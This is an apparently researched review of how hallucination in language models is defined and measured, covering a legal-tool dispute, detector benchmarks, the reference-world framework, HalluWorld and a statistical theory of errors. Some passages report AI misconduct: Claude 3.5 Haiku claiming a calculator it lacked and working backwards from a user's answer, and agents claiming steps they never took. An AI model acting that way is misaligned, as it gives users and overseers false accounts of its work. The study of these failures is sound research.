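| True but not in the leaflet | 12 | – | – | 12 | – | 12 |
| False and contradicts the leaflet | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| False and copied from the leaflet | 6 | – | 6 | – | 6 | 6 |
| False and not in the leaflet | 5 | – | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
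| Abstention | 10 | – | – | – | 10 | – |
| **Total counted** | **100** | **9** | **20** | **26** | **30** | **32** |

The hallucination rate ranges from 9% to 32% depending on the definition, even though nobody disagrees about the facts. Definitions that give similar rates still count different answers. Only 14 of the 20 false answers are also among the 26 unsupported ones, so a developer who removed every unsupported answer would delete 12 true answers and leave 6 false ones.

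The definition can also decide which of two chatbots looks better. Suppose a more literal chatbot answers the same questions and gives 62 true and supported answers, 5 true additions, 4 answers that contradict the leaflet, 16 that repeat the leaflet's mistakes, 3 false answers about things the leaflet doesn't mention, and 10 abstentions. It looks better than the original chatbot if hallucination means unsupported content (12% of responses, compared with 26%), but worse if it means false content (23%, compared with 20%).

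Gaps this large can occur in real data. In the news summaries that Cao and colleagues checked, 2% of the details misrepresented the article and 32% had no support in it. If the articles were accurate, at most 17% of the details were false.

### Audits of published research

Readers can allow for these differences if researchers state their definitions, but many don't. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues examined 103 papers on hallucination, mostly from conferences on language technology, published up to April 2024. Of these, 44 defined the term and 87 tried to measure it, so at least 43 tried to measure hallucination without defining it. The papers that relied on statistical measures used 25 different ones between them.

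The audit found 31 frameworks, each a different combination of attributes such as sounding confident, contradicting the source or being inconsistent with real-world facts. This number may overstate the disagreement, because two definitions that differ only in whether they mention a confident tone would count as separate frameworks, even though they might classify nearly every output the same way.

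Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also surveyed 171 people, mostly academics, about hallucination. Respondents' definitions fell into 12 frameworks, and most concerned factuality or faithfulness. One AI researcher's definition, "When the model confidently states something that is not true", would exclude the chatbot's 12 true additions. The survey also asked how often people encountered hallucinations, which it defined as content that is factually incorrect or unrelated to the input, and 29% of respondents said they encountered them frequently. A question about false content alone might have produced a lower figure.

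*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) examined 64 evaluations in which people judged whether text contained hallucinations. Most evaluators compared the output with its source. Only 7 papers checked it against outside knowledge, and 11 did not make clear what counted as true. One medical definition counted missing information as a hallucination if it could lead to errors in treatment. None of the five counts in the leaflet example would include such omissions. Under another definition, annotators were to mark a text as hallucinated "even if there is one stuff that is not correct", or if it was gibberish.

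In 27 of the evaluations, the researchers did not report annotator agreement, so readers can't tell whether different people would have applied the definition the same way. They reported low agreement in only 2. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that researchers sometimes leave out agreement scores when they are low, perhaps because they expect reviewers to reject the paper.

These audits show that readers often can't tell what a published rate counts. The auditors did not relabel any outputs, so the audits don't show how much the rates would change under another definition. Some of the variety in definitions is reasonable, since summaries and open questions call for different standards of truth. Researchers who publish no definition may still have given their annotators a clear one.

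The results of the audits also depend on what counts as defining a term. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found a definition in 43% of papers, whereas Schmidtová and colleagues found one in all but 5 of their 64 evaluations. Part of the difference must come from the choice of papers, because researchers who ask people to judge hallucinations have more reason to explain the word. But Schmidtová and colleagues also recorded "even the most vague statements". Two of them rechecked all the entries, but they didn't measure how well they agreed when they read the papers.

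### A dispute over legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which sell databases of cases and statutes to lawyers, now offer chatbots that retrieve documents from those databases before answering. In the spring of 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these products on 202 legal questions for *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33%.

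The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect, meaning it contained any false information, or "misgrounded", meaning it was correct but cited a source that didn't support it. For example, the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, but an answer that cites *Miranda v. Arizona* for this is a hallucination because that case has nothing to do with marriage. An answer that makes the same claim without a citation is only "incomplete".

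Other researchers would classify these two answers differently. Norman and colleagues would count the answer without a citation as a hallucination because it is unverified. The study of made-up references in scientific papers would presumably accept the reference to *Miranda*, because the case exists.

LexisNexis objected to the definition. According to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), its chief product officer said that the researchers had "taken a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination" and that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* it explained that this promise covered only the linked citations, not whole answers.

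Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could keep this promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question. They also describe asking Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. It offered one, with a citation to a real case.

Thomson Reuters executives used "hallucination" in two ways. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, said in an interview that retrieving documents reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues quote this as a claim that their results contradict. But LawSites printed the rest of Dahn's answer, in which he explained that made-up case names and statutes had become rare. Another executive had defined hallucinations as responses that sound plausible "but are completely false", a definition that covers far more than made-up cases.

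Dahn's "nearly zero" and the researchers' 33% could therefore both be right. Magesh and colleagues print ten of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations. All ten include a false statement, nine of them about real cases or statutes. In one, the tool says the Supreme Court set a rule about fraudulent loans that is the opposite of what it decided. Only one involves invented legal text, a nonexistent paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules. Ten selected examples can't establish a rate, but they suggest that the two sides differ mainly over whether a false statement about a real case is a hallucination, and less over misgrounded answers.

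Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, later proposed replacing "hallucinations" with "errors". He argued that people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications, while customers care at least as much about wrong statements based on real cases. He therefore concedes much of Magesh and colleagues' case for a wider count, but he disagrees with them about harm. Dahn thinks a wrong reference in a correct answer does little damage, because a lawyer who reads the cited case will notice the mistake. Magesh and colleagues think misused real cases may be more dangerous than invented ones, because a lawyer has to read them to notice anything wrong.

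The definition doesn't explain the whole gap between the study's figures and the companies'. Thomson Reuters reported that the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in the company's tests, whereas Magesh and colleagues rated only 42% of the tool's answers accurate. The company suggested that the study included kinds of questions its customers rarely ask. The researchers chose difficult questions, and they state that their figures aren't estimates of how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in practice.

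The unit of counting matters too. Because one false statement makes a whole answer a hallucination, a longer answer has more chances to fail. The Westlaw tool's answers averaged 350 words and those of Lexis+ AI 219. Suppose that errors are independent and equally common per word in both products. The rate of 17% for Lexis+ AI would then rise, at Westlaw's length, to

1 − (1 − 0.17)^(350/219) ≈ 0.26

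On this rough estimate, length accounts for about half the difference between 17% and 33%.

Leaving out unanswered questions changes the comparison again. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates across all the questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, mostly refusals, to 62% of them. Among only the questions each product answered, Ask Practical Law AI's rate was more than twice that of Lexis+ AI.

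People can apply the definition consistently. A labeler who had only the written criteria agreed with the original labels on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.77). This agreement does not show that the definition matches what a lawyer understands by "hallucination-free".

LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* describes an attorney who defended a filing by quoting LexisNexis's promise and was later fined $3,500. LexisNexis has since changed the title of the post containing the promise from "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" citations. In the reworded text, LexisNexis (2024) calls its linked citations "verified and reliable". LLRX also warns against using the study's rates to judge legal tools in 2026, because the tools have improved a great deal.

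### Benchmarks and detectors that disagree

Researchers usually test hallucination detectors on benchmarks of labeled model outputs. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, inconsistent definitions make the results of these tests very hard to compare.

The leaflet example shows how this could happen. A detector that flags all 26 unsupported answers and nothing else would have an F1 score of 100 on a benchmark that labels unsupported answers as hallucinations. On a benchmark that labels false answers as hallucinations, the same detector would find 14 of the 20 hallucinations and raise 12 false alarms, for a score of 61. A useless detector that flags all 100 responses would score 33 if the labels mark false answers, and 48 if they mark answers that are false or unsupported.

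Real detectors show similar patterns. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) compares automatic measures of hallucination across several datasets. It reports little or no correlation among the measures' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, or on FaithDial, a set of conversations based on supplied text. Critic was among the best measures on the Begin dataset but did poorly on HaluEval, while Q² NLI did well on HaluEval and worse than chance on Begin. UniEval scored high on parts of Begin because it classified nearly everything as hallucinated.

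Differing definitions could explain these results, but the datasets also differ in subject, writing and share of hallucinated responses. A better test varies the kind of error while keeping the detectors the same. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) does this for several statistics calculated from a model's internal activity. One of them, matrix entropy, detected incoherent answers almost perfectly and scored 0.92, where 0.5 is chance, on the most severe factual errors in mathematics. On answers that sounded less confident than they should, every statistic scored between 0.59 and 0.69.

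Matrix entropy would therefore look better on a benchmark that follows Ji and colleagues in counting "nonsensical" text as hallucination than on one made up only of fluent falsehoods. This is good evidence that the definition can affect which detector performs best. But the best statistic also depended on the subject of the questions, so two benchmarks with the same definition could still rank detectors differently.

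Some detectors fail even when the definition stays the same, so a shared definition of hallucination would not fix them. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) discusses SAPLMA, which is designed to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. When researchers added negations to the test sentences, its accuracy fell to chance, although the standard was still truth. SAPLMA had apparently learned to recognize something narrower, such as sentences that are true and contain no negation.

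*OpenHalDet* (2026) makes comparisons between detectors fairer by testing them on the same responses and labels for each model and dataset. It leaves abstentions out of its main results. However, an LLM assigns the labels by comparing each response with reference answers, so a correct response could count as a hallucination if the references are incomplete. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how benchmarks are built, points out that a benchmark's labels and mix of errors limit what a score on it can prove. For instance, a detector that does well on errors planted by researchers may do worse on errors that models make on their own.

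Researchers could find out how much of the disagreement comes from definitions by labeling one set of responses once under each definition and scoring the same detectors against each set of labels. Since the subject matter, models and detectors would stay the same, any change in the detectors' ranking would come from the labels.

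## A general definition that names its standard of truth

Researchers can label the same responses under several definitions only if each definition specifies what to check a claim against. Liu and colleagues, who posed the puzzle about Sherlock Holmes's address, first posted their definition in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026. It requires whoever uses it to specify the standard of truth, so the same test can apply to summaries, open questions and software agents even when their standards differ.

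### The parts of the definition

The standard of truth is a "reference world", written W = (S, H, R). S is a set of possible states, such as arrangements of pieces on a chessboard. H is a set of possible histories, such as the moves so far or the user's instructions. R is a set of rules that limit which states can go with which histories. The reference world is what a system's "world model" ought to match. In AI, that term usually means the system's own picture of its surroundings, which may be mistaken.

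The evaluator also specifies a view, V, which is the part of the world the model can see when it answers a given input x. A conflict policy, P, determines which source prevails when two disagree. For instance, a retrieved document might override what the model learned in training. The evaluator then splits the output y into a set C(y) of claims that the user can observe. Finally, a truth function based on W and P gives each claim c one of three values:

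T(x, c) ∈ {true, false, unknown}

An output y contains a hallucination if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y). Unknown claims do not count as hallucinations, however many the output contains.

The view affects the result less than its place in the scheme suggests. A limited view may explain why a model makes a false claim, but the claim still counts as a hallucination. In one of the paper's examples, a model with no documents to consult names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The view is empty, but the world still contains the prize records, so the claim is false and the answer is a hallucination.

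### A missed forecast and a missing button

In one of the paper's cases, a model summarizes a news article. According to the article, TechCorp's quarterly revenue was $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion analysts expected. Its chief executive, Jane Smith, attributed the shortfall to supply chain disruptions in Southeast Asia, and the stock fell 8%. In the model's summary, TechCorp exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, and Smith praised its strong performance despite supply chain challenges.

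In another case, a user tells a web agent, a model that operates web pages, to click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The form has fields for a card number and security code, and its two buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent tries to click a button with the identifier "submit-btn" and writes that it will now click the Submit button to complete the payment.

| Part | Earnings summary | Web agent |
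|---|---|---|
| States | The facts in the article | The structure of the current page |
| History | The instruction to summarize | The user's instruction and the agent's earlier steps |
| Rules | The article is complete and authoritative | The page's code lists every element the agent can use |
| View | The whole article | The page's code |
| Conflict policy | The article is the only source of truth | The page overrides the instruction |
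| True claims | Revenue was $2.1 billion | None |
| False claims | TechCorp exceeded expectations; Smith praised its strong performance | A button called "submit-btn" exists; a Submit button is available |

Both outputs are hallucinations. The claim about expectations reverses what the article reports. The claim about Smith is less clear, because a chief executive can explain a shortfall and praise the company in the same interview. Liu and colleagues mark it false because it conflicts with the word "shortfall". Under their rule that the article is complete, they could also have marked it false because the article doesn't mention any praise. If neither argument holds, the claim's truth is unknown. The summary still contains a hallucination, but an evaluator who counts false claims would find one instead of two.

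### False beliefs and bad plans

The user mentioned a Submit button, so the agent had some reason to expect one. But the conflict policy gives the page priority over the user's instruction, because the instruction doesn't determine what is on the page.

Liu and colleagues use this case to separate hallucination from two other errors. An agent hallucinates if it has a false belief about its environment. It makes a planning error if its beliefs are right but its action is wrong, for example if it sees the "Confirm Payment" button and clicks it before entering the card number. It makes an instruction-following error if its beliefs are right but it ignores the goal. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A better way to read pages would help an agent that misreads them, but not one that reads them correctly and plans badly.

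The distinction is harder to apply when the agent acts without explaining itself. Clicking a button that doesn't exist implies a belief that it does. But if the agent clicks "Cancel", it may have mistaken that button for the one that sends the payment, or it may have identified the button correctly and chosen badly. An evaluator would need the agent's reasons to tell the difference, and the reasons an agent gives may not be the ones that produced the action.

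*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a different definition for agents, counting an action as a hallucination if it is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, its history or what it observes. In one case, an agent has to message two colleagues about their passwords. It fails to switch from Mike Chen's chat to Mark Johnson's, assumes that it succeeded, and sends Mark's password to Mike. Liu and colleagues would also call this a hallucination, because the agent has a false belief about which chat is open, but they would not count an action that merely breaks an instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested models at moments chosen because agents tend to hallucinate there, and GPT-4o did so in 34% of cases.

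Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different group, use "hallucination" much more broadly in *AgentHallu*. They consider only runs that end in a plausible answer, and label a run as hallucinated if that answer is wrong. Their 14 types of hallucination include failing to use a necessary tool, which could be just a planning error. They also asked models to find the step that caused each wrong answer. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it 41.1% of the time, and only 14.6% of the time when the error was in tool use. Human annotators initially agreed on the step in 77.9% of cases.

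The reference-world definition easily covers the narrower term "execution hallucinations", which the survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses for cases where an agent claims to have completed a step that it never performed. The claim is false because the history H doesn't contain that step.

### HalluWorld

Checking claims automatically requires worlds in which every relevant fact is on record. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, much the same team that proposed the definition, built a benchmark from three kinds of world:

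- **Gridworlds** are small maps, presented as text, with doors, keys, fires and rising water. There are 33 levels and 839 questions.
- **Chess** has 350 questions. Most concern positions taken from real puzzles and then changed by 14 random legal moves, so that the model can't rely on games it has seen.
- **Terminal tasks** use records of GPT-4o-mini typing commands into a Linux computer to complete 110 software tasks. The 529 questions ask what happened. The researchers deliberately chose an older model because its sessions would be longer and messier.

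Some questions ask the model to report something visible, and others ask it to remember an earlier observation or predict the effect of an action. Others combine several skills or, except in chess, test whether the model recognizes the limits of its evidence. The table shows the percentage of answers that counted as hallucinations for five of the models, all since overtaken by newer ones. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and o3 could reason at length before answering.

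| Model | Gridworld: reading | Gridworld: predicting | Gridworld: limits of evidence | Chess: all questions | Terminal: reading | Terminal: limits of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 23.1 |
| o3 | 0.3 | 26.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 23.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7 | 25.2 | 3.4 | 24.7 | 9.5 | 39.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.4 | 47.4 | 1.9 | 44.5 | 57.1 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 29.0 | 0.5 | 62.9 | 35.2 | 47.1 |

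The three reasoning models rarely misread a gridworld but got about a quarter of the predictions wrong. Error rates varied widely between levels. In one level, the model has to work out which tiles rising water will cover by a later step. Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors there, while o3 got 43.3% of the answers wrong. The researchers conclude that different hallucinations come from distinct kinds of failure. The uneven rates fit that conclusion, but the questions test only what models state, so they can't show what went wrong inside the models.

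The benchmark's main advantage is that researchers can change one part of the definition and keep the rest fixed. In one gridworld level, every trigger has a permanent effect. Adding a notice that correctly states this rule changed the view but not the world. With the notice, Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning hallucinated in 42.0% of its answers, up from 28.4%, while o3's rate fell from 18.8% to 13.7%.

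Extended reasoning also had mixed effects. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's hallucination rate on gridworld predictions from 19.7% to 24.0%, perhaps because a longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to invent intermediate states. On the terminal questions, the same model's accuracy rose from 79.2% without reasoning to 86.2% with the most. In chess, GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 48.3% of its answers without reasoning and 0.3% with it. (Models without reasoning had only 256 tokens for an answer, whereas the others had about 16,000 for thinking.)

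The chess result suggests that the benchmark often measures whether a model can work something out. In one gridworld question, GPT-4o had to count the blue balls in view and answered 15 when there were 14. This answer is a false claim about the world, so the definition counts it as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues insist that they don't call every wrong answer a hallucination. But when the answer must be a number or a yes or no, nearly every wrong answer is a false claim, so it is hard to tell hallucinations from other wrong answers.

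The terminal results also depend on a model's judgment. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions from records of the sessions and rated how answerable they were, and the researchers kept only those with the top rating. The stored answers make scoring automatic, but they are less reliable than answers a chess program calculates from the rules.

### Unknown claims

Depending on the evaluator's rules, the definition can allow true additions that the source doesn't mention, which is an advantage over definitions that require support. In the town leaflet example, the hallucination rate is 9% if the leaflet is the reference world, because the 17 answers about things it doesn't mention count as unknown. If the evaluator adds the rule from the TechCorp case, that the source is complete, those answers count as false and the rate rises to 26%. If the town's records are the reference world instead, the rate is 20%.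 The definition permits any of these rates, but the evaluator has to state the assumptions behind the one reported.

It can also be hard to distinguish false claims from unknown ones. In another of the paper's cases, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia. According to a retrieved article, Freedonia is a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that two million people live in Freedonia. Liu and colleagues mark the claim about the capital as false but the claim about the population as unknown, even though a fictional country has no real inhabitants either.

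Excluding unknown claims also means the definition misses some fabrications. In a *MIRAGE-Bench* case, an agent asks a colleague for a list of people at a meeting, and the colleague asks which department organized it. Nothing the agent has seen answers this question, but a DeepSeek model acting as the agent replies that it was Engineering. *MIRAGE-Bench* counts the reply as a hallucination. If the reference world contains only what the agent has seen, the reply is unknown, so the definition does not count it as a hallucination. If the reference world also contains the company's records, the reply is a hallucination only if the guess was wrong.

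*HalluWorld* departs from the formal definition in one gridworld level, which has sealed rooms that the model never sees inside. The correct answer to some questions there is "can't determine", and a confident guess counts as a hallucination even if it is true in the reference world. This verdict follows from the definition only if an evaluator treats a confident answer as including the claim that the evidence settles the question. That reading is sensible, but the formal test doesn't require it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that unknown and hedged claims may need separate rules.

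In the terminal results, *HalluWorld* interprets the high rates on questions about the limits of evidence as a failure to abstain. But in both of the example questions it prints, the correct answer is that the evidence contradicts the statement, so a model could get such a question wrong by being too cautious.

### Choices left to the evaluator

No complete reference world exists for open questions, so Liu and colleagues recommend a limited source with a fixed version, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. "True" then means only that a claim agrees with that source. This makes results repeatable, but if the source contains a mistake, a model that corrects it counts as hallucinating.

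The rules can make a statement true in a world even if no one has written it down. If they include the laws of logic and the axioms of mathematics, Erdős's unit distance conjecture was false before anyone disproved it, so the model that found the disproof was not hallucinating. This case was a problem for definitions based on grounding in the training data. But the evaluator still has to check the proof to learn what value the truth function gives.

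Whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on which claims the evaluator extracts, as well as on the choice of world. The legal answer that cites *Miranda v. Arizona* for the right to same-sex marriage contains a falsehood only if the evaluator extracts the claim that *Miranda* supports that right, as Magesh and colleagues would. Someone who uses "hallucination" only for invented cases would extract only claims that a case exists. An evaluator can state either position precisely within the framework, but the framework doesn't determine which one a lawyer should adopt.

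Different policies can also lead to different verdicts on the same answer, and Liu and colleagues accept that the choice of policy may be subjective when sources disagree. In defense of the framework, they argue that evaluators already make these choices without stating them. Getting evaluators to state them is a modest aim, but it would have helped in the dispute over legal research tools.

### Retrieval, calibration and the model's internal picture

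Liu and colleagues disagree with researchers who see hallucination mainly as a problem of access to information, which better retrieval of documents would solve. They argue that retrieval widens the view and helps most when the world consists of separate facts that documents contain. A model can still misread what it retrieves, as in the TechCorp summary, where the model had the whole article. Retrieval also can't supply an answer that the model must infer, such as whether birds could fly if gravity doubled. The chess results support this argument, since Claude Opus 4.6 got 48% of the questions about the effects of moves wrong even though it had the whole board in view and could reason at length.

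Others see hallucination as a calibration problem, a mismatch between a model's confidence and its chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues, for example, blame scoring that rewards a guess over "I don't know". Geva Pipek (2026), in *Position: Hallucinations Undermine Trust*, argues that models have improved on factual questions mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at distinguishing questions they can answer correctly from those they can't.

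Liu and colleagues agree that better calibration reduces hallucination but argue that it isn't enough. They imagine an agent whose internal picture of a web page lacks a Submit button that exists on the page. A well-calibrated agent would say that it is unsure how to proceed, which avoids hallucination but leaves the task unfinished. This is a good argument that calibration can't replace an accurate picture of the page, but a weak reply to someone who wants to stop hallucinations, because the calibrated agent doesn't hallucinate under Liu and colleagues' own definition.

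The example also shows that Liu and colleagues describe hallucination as "inaccurate (internal) world modeling" that the user can observe, but test only the claims in the output. They grant that a model's internal picture and its output can differ in accuracy. A model with an excellent internal picture can still hallucinate by making overconfident statements about things it can't see, and one with a poor picture can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

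They also want to exclude errors of incentive, in which a model may represent its own uncertainty internally but answers confidently because its training rewarded confidence. The formal test can't exclude these errors. For example, it counts all three of DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai as hallucinations. The model may have had a wrong date stored each time, which would be an inaccurate picture of the world, or it may have had no date and guessed, which would be an error of incentive. We can't tell which from the false dates alone.

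## What explanations of hallucination need from a definition

The definitions covered so far can't separate a guess from an error that the model learned in training, because they compare the output with something else, such as the facts, a source or a reference world. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, object that such categories "classify the text" and leave out the reader, who may or may not believe it. The categories also leave out the process that produced the text, which an explanation has to describe.

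A serious objection to both kinds of definition is that the outputs they count as hallucinations may not match any class of causes. Several processes may produce hallucinations, or one process may produce both hallucinations and other outputs. In either case, a search for a general explanation of hallucination would fail however well researchers conducted it.

### One label for many processes

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about LLMs, reports work that connects hallucinations with three kinds of uncertainty. The model may lack a relevant document or the ability to do the task, or the question may be ambiguous. These problems need different remedies, since supplying a document won't clarify an ambiguous question. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) lists shallow pattern matching, incorrect backtracking and overthinking among the causes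 in models that reason at length before answering. Müller and colleagues add a cause from later training. People who rate a model's answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them, which can teach the model to go along with a user's mistake.

Even a single type of error can have several causes. In 2025, researchers traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on problems that required the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out directly. In one case the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation behind its number. In another case the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model changed its working to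 match. A reader who sees only the cosine can't tell whether the model made it up or worked it out from the user's answer.

*Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio, 2026) tested one possible common cause of hallucinations, conflicts within a model's knowledge that arise because its training data are fixed and out of date. It concluded that the internal activity associated with hallucinations could not be reduced to the activity associated with such conflicts. This evidence is weak because the study examined hallucinations in LLaMA-3-8B but conflicts in Falcon-7B, so part of the mismatch may come from differences between the models.

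### One process, right and wrong answers

Suppose a model has no information about the birthdays of 365 people and picks a random date for each. On average, it gets one right and 364 wrong. Under a definition based on false output, only the 364 wrong dates are hallucinations, although the model guessed all 365 the same way.

The measured rate then depends on the odds of guessing correctly as well as the process. Random guessing produces hallucinations on 50% of true-or-false questions, 75% of questions with four options and 99.7% of questions about birthdays. The model knows equally little in all three cases, but someone comparing the figures might conclude that it has a special problem with birthdays.

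The answer of 0.8 for the cosine is similar to a lucky guess. The true value is about 0.755 (with the angle in radians), so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place. A lenient marker would accept it, even though the model got it from the user's suggestion.

One possible repair is to count lucky guesses as hallucinations. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* reports a definition by Dziri and colleagues under which a response is a hallucination if it can't be fully verified from its source, even if parts of it are true. This definition covers the birthday that was guessed correctly, but it also covers the summary that correctly identified "Mr Juncker" as the president of the European Commission, which the program may well have learned from many articles. The definition doesn't distinguish recall from lucky guessing, because a source document contains no information about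 how the model arrived at its words.

In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and found that some of the same internal components contribute to both factual errors and invention that users want. They replaced each component's activity with its average value, so that it no longer responded to the particular text, and measured how much less creative the model's short stories became. They then disabled the ten components that mattered most for creativity, one at a time, while the model answered factual questions. For several of the ten, this improved accuracy by clearly more than disabling randomly chosen components did.

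Glazer and colleagues acknowledge that they use "hallucination" narrowly, for a fluent but incorrect answer to a factual question. Their result suggests that a class based on the underlying process would have to be wider, because a component that helps to invent a character may also help to invent a fact. The evidence is limited, because only some of the ten components stood out from the random ones, and the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer. A less creative model might therefore score better just by wording its answers more conventionally. The answers hardly changed in length, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

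### The view that all output is indifferent to truth

Some philosophers argue that developers design chatbots to produce convincing text, not to report how the world is. They conclude that the output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. On this view, a false answer isn't a malfunction, because the model produces it in the same way as a true one, and the true answer is bullshit too.

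The argument is meant to hold whether or not chatbots have intentions. A chatbot without intentions doesn't intend to convey the truth, and one whose design gives it something like intentions aims to pass for a normal conversation partner. Müller and colleagues take the objection to the word "hallucination" seriously, but reply that users still encounter confident falsehoods, whatever they are called, and have to decide what to do about them.

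The view that hallucination is indifference to truth fits the way an LLM generates text, since no step checks for truth, and it deals easily with lucky guesses. But it applies equally to everything a model writes. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but they often get a stranger's wrong. If a model produces both answers with equal indifference to truth, that indifference can't explain why it gets one wrong more often than the other, which is what people want to know when they ask why models hallucinate.

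### Telling valid statements from errors

According to a machine translation study cited in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, nobody had empirically validated a coherent theory of hallucination as of 2021. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* now offers a general theory that doesn't require hallucinations to share an internal process. It compares generating text with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid, and proves that a model that would do badly at judging must also make errors when generating text.

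The judging task is called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid strings drawn from real text, and the other half are errors chosen at random. The theory turns the base model into a judge by looking at the probability it gives each string. If there are |E| possible errors, the judge accepts a string when its probability is above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Corollary 1 of the paper then states that

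err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the judge gets wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that the judge accepts and the share of real text that it accepts.

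To see how the terms fit together, suppose a language consists only of statements giving the birthdays of 1,000 people, whom real text mentions equally often. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, so the judge's threshold is 1/364,000. A model that knows no birthdays spreads its probability evenly over all 365,000 statements. Each gets 1/365,000, which is just below the threshold, so the judge rejects every statement and errs only on the 1,000 true ones. The table also shows a model that knows 500 of the birthdays and guesses the rest.

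| Quantity | Model that knows no birthdays | Model that knows half |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items misjudged (err_iiv) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Ratio of valid strings to errors | 1/364 | 1/364 |
| Miscalibration (δ) | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest error rate the corollary allows | 99.7% | 49.7% |
| Actual error rate | 99.7% | 49.9% |

The ratio of valid strings to errors, which is small, adjusts for lucky guesses. The corollary would be much weaker if each person had only two possible birthdays, because guesses would often be right.

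The corollary holds because a judge can go wrong by accepting errors or by rejecting valid strings, and both mistakes imply that a calibrated model produces errors. The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a fairly high probability, so the model will sometimes produce it. If the judge rejects half of real text and the model is calibrated, about half of the model's output also consists of strings that the judge rejects. Few of these strings are valid and each valid one has a low probability, so most of that half must be errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid strings make up only half of the test.

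This conclusion need not hold for a miscalibrated model. If "I don't know" is a valid string, a model that produces nothing else makes no errors. Because it produces that phrase far more often than real text does, δ is almost 1 and the corollary no longer requires any errors. Pretraining tends to remove such miscalibration, because if a model gave too little probability to the strings above the threshold, scaling up all their probabilities would improve its predictions. Later training optimizes for other objectives and can increase miscalibration. The theory therefore predicts errors in base models, but the paper explicitly rejects the claim that every language model must hallucinate. For example, a program could answer some questions with a database and a calculator and abstain from the rest.

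### Facts seen once

The corollary doesn't specify how many statements a model will misjudge. For facts without a pattern, the paper estimates that number from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

The estimate uses an idea of Alan Turing's. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be of a new species. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all. The model's unavoidable errors concern these missing birthdays, since it may have memorized the ones that appear once.

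For birthdays, Theorem 2 states that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate and N is the number of training examples. The familiar prediction that a singleton rate of 20% leads to an error rate of at least 20% leaves out the correction terms. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum is about 19% with a billion examples but only 8% with a million. The paper also proves that some calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to the singleton rate, so no one could prove a much higher minimum.

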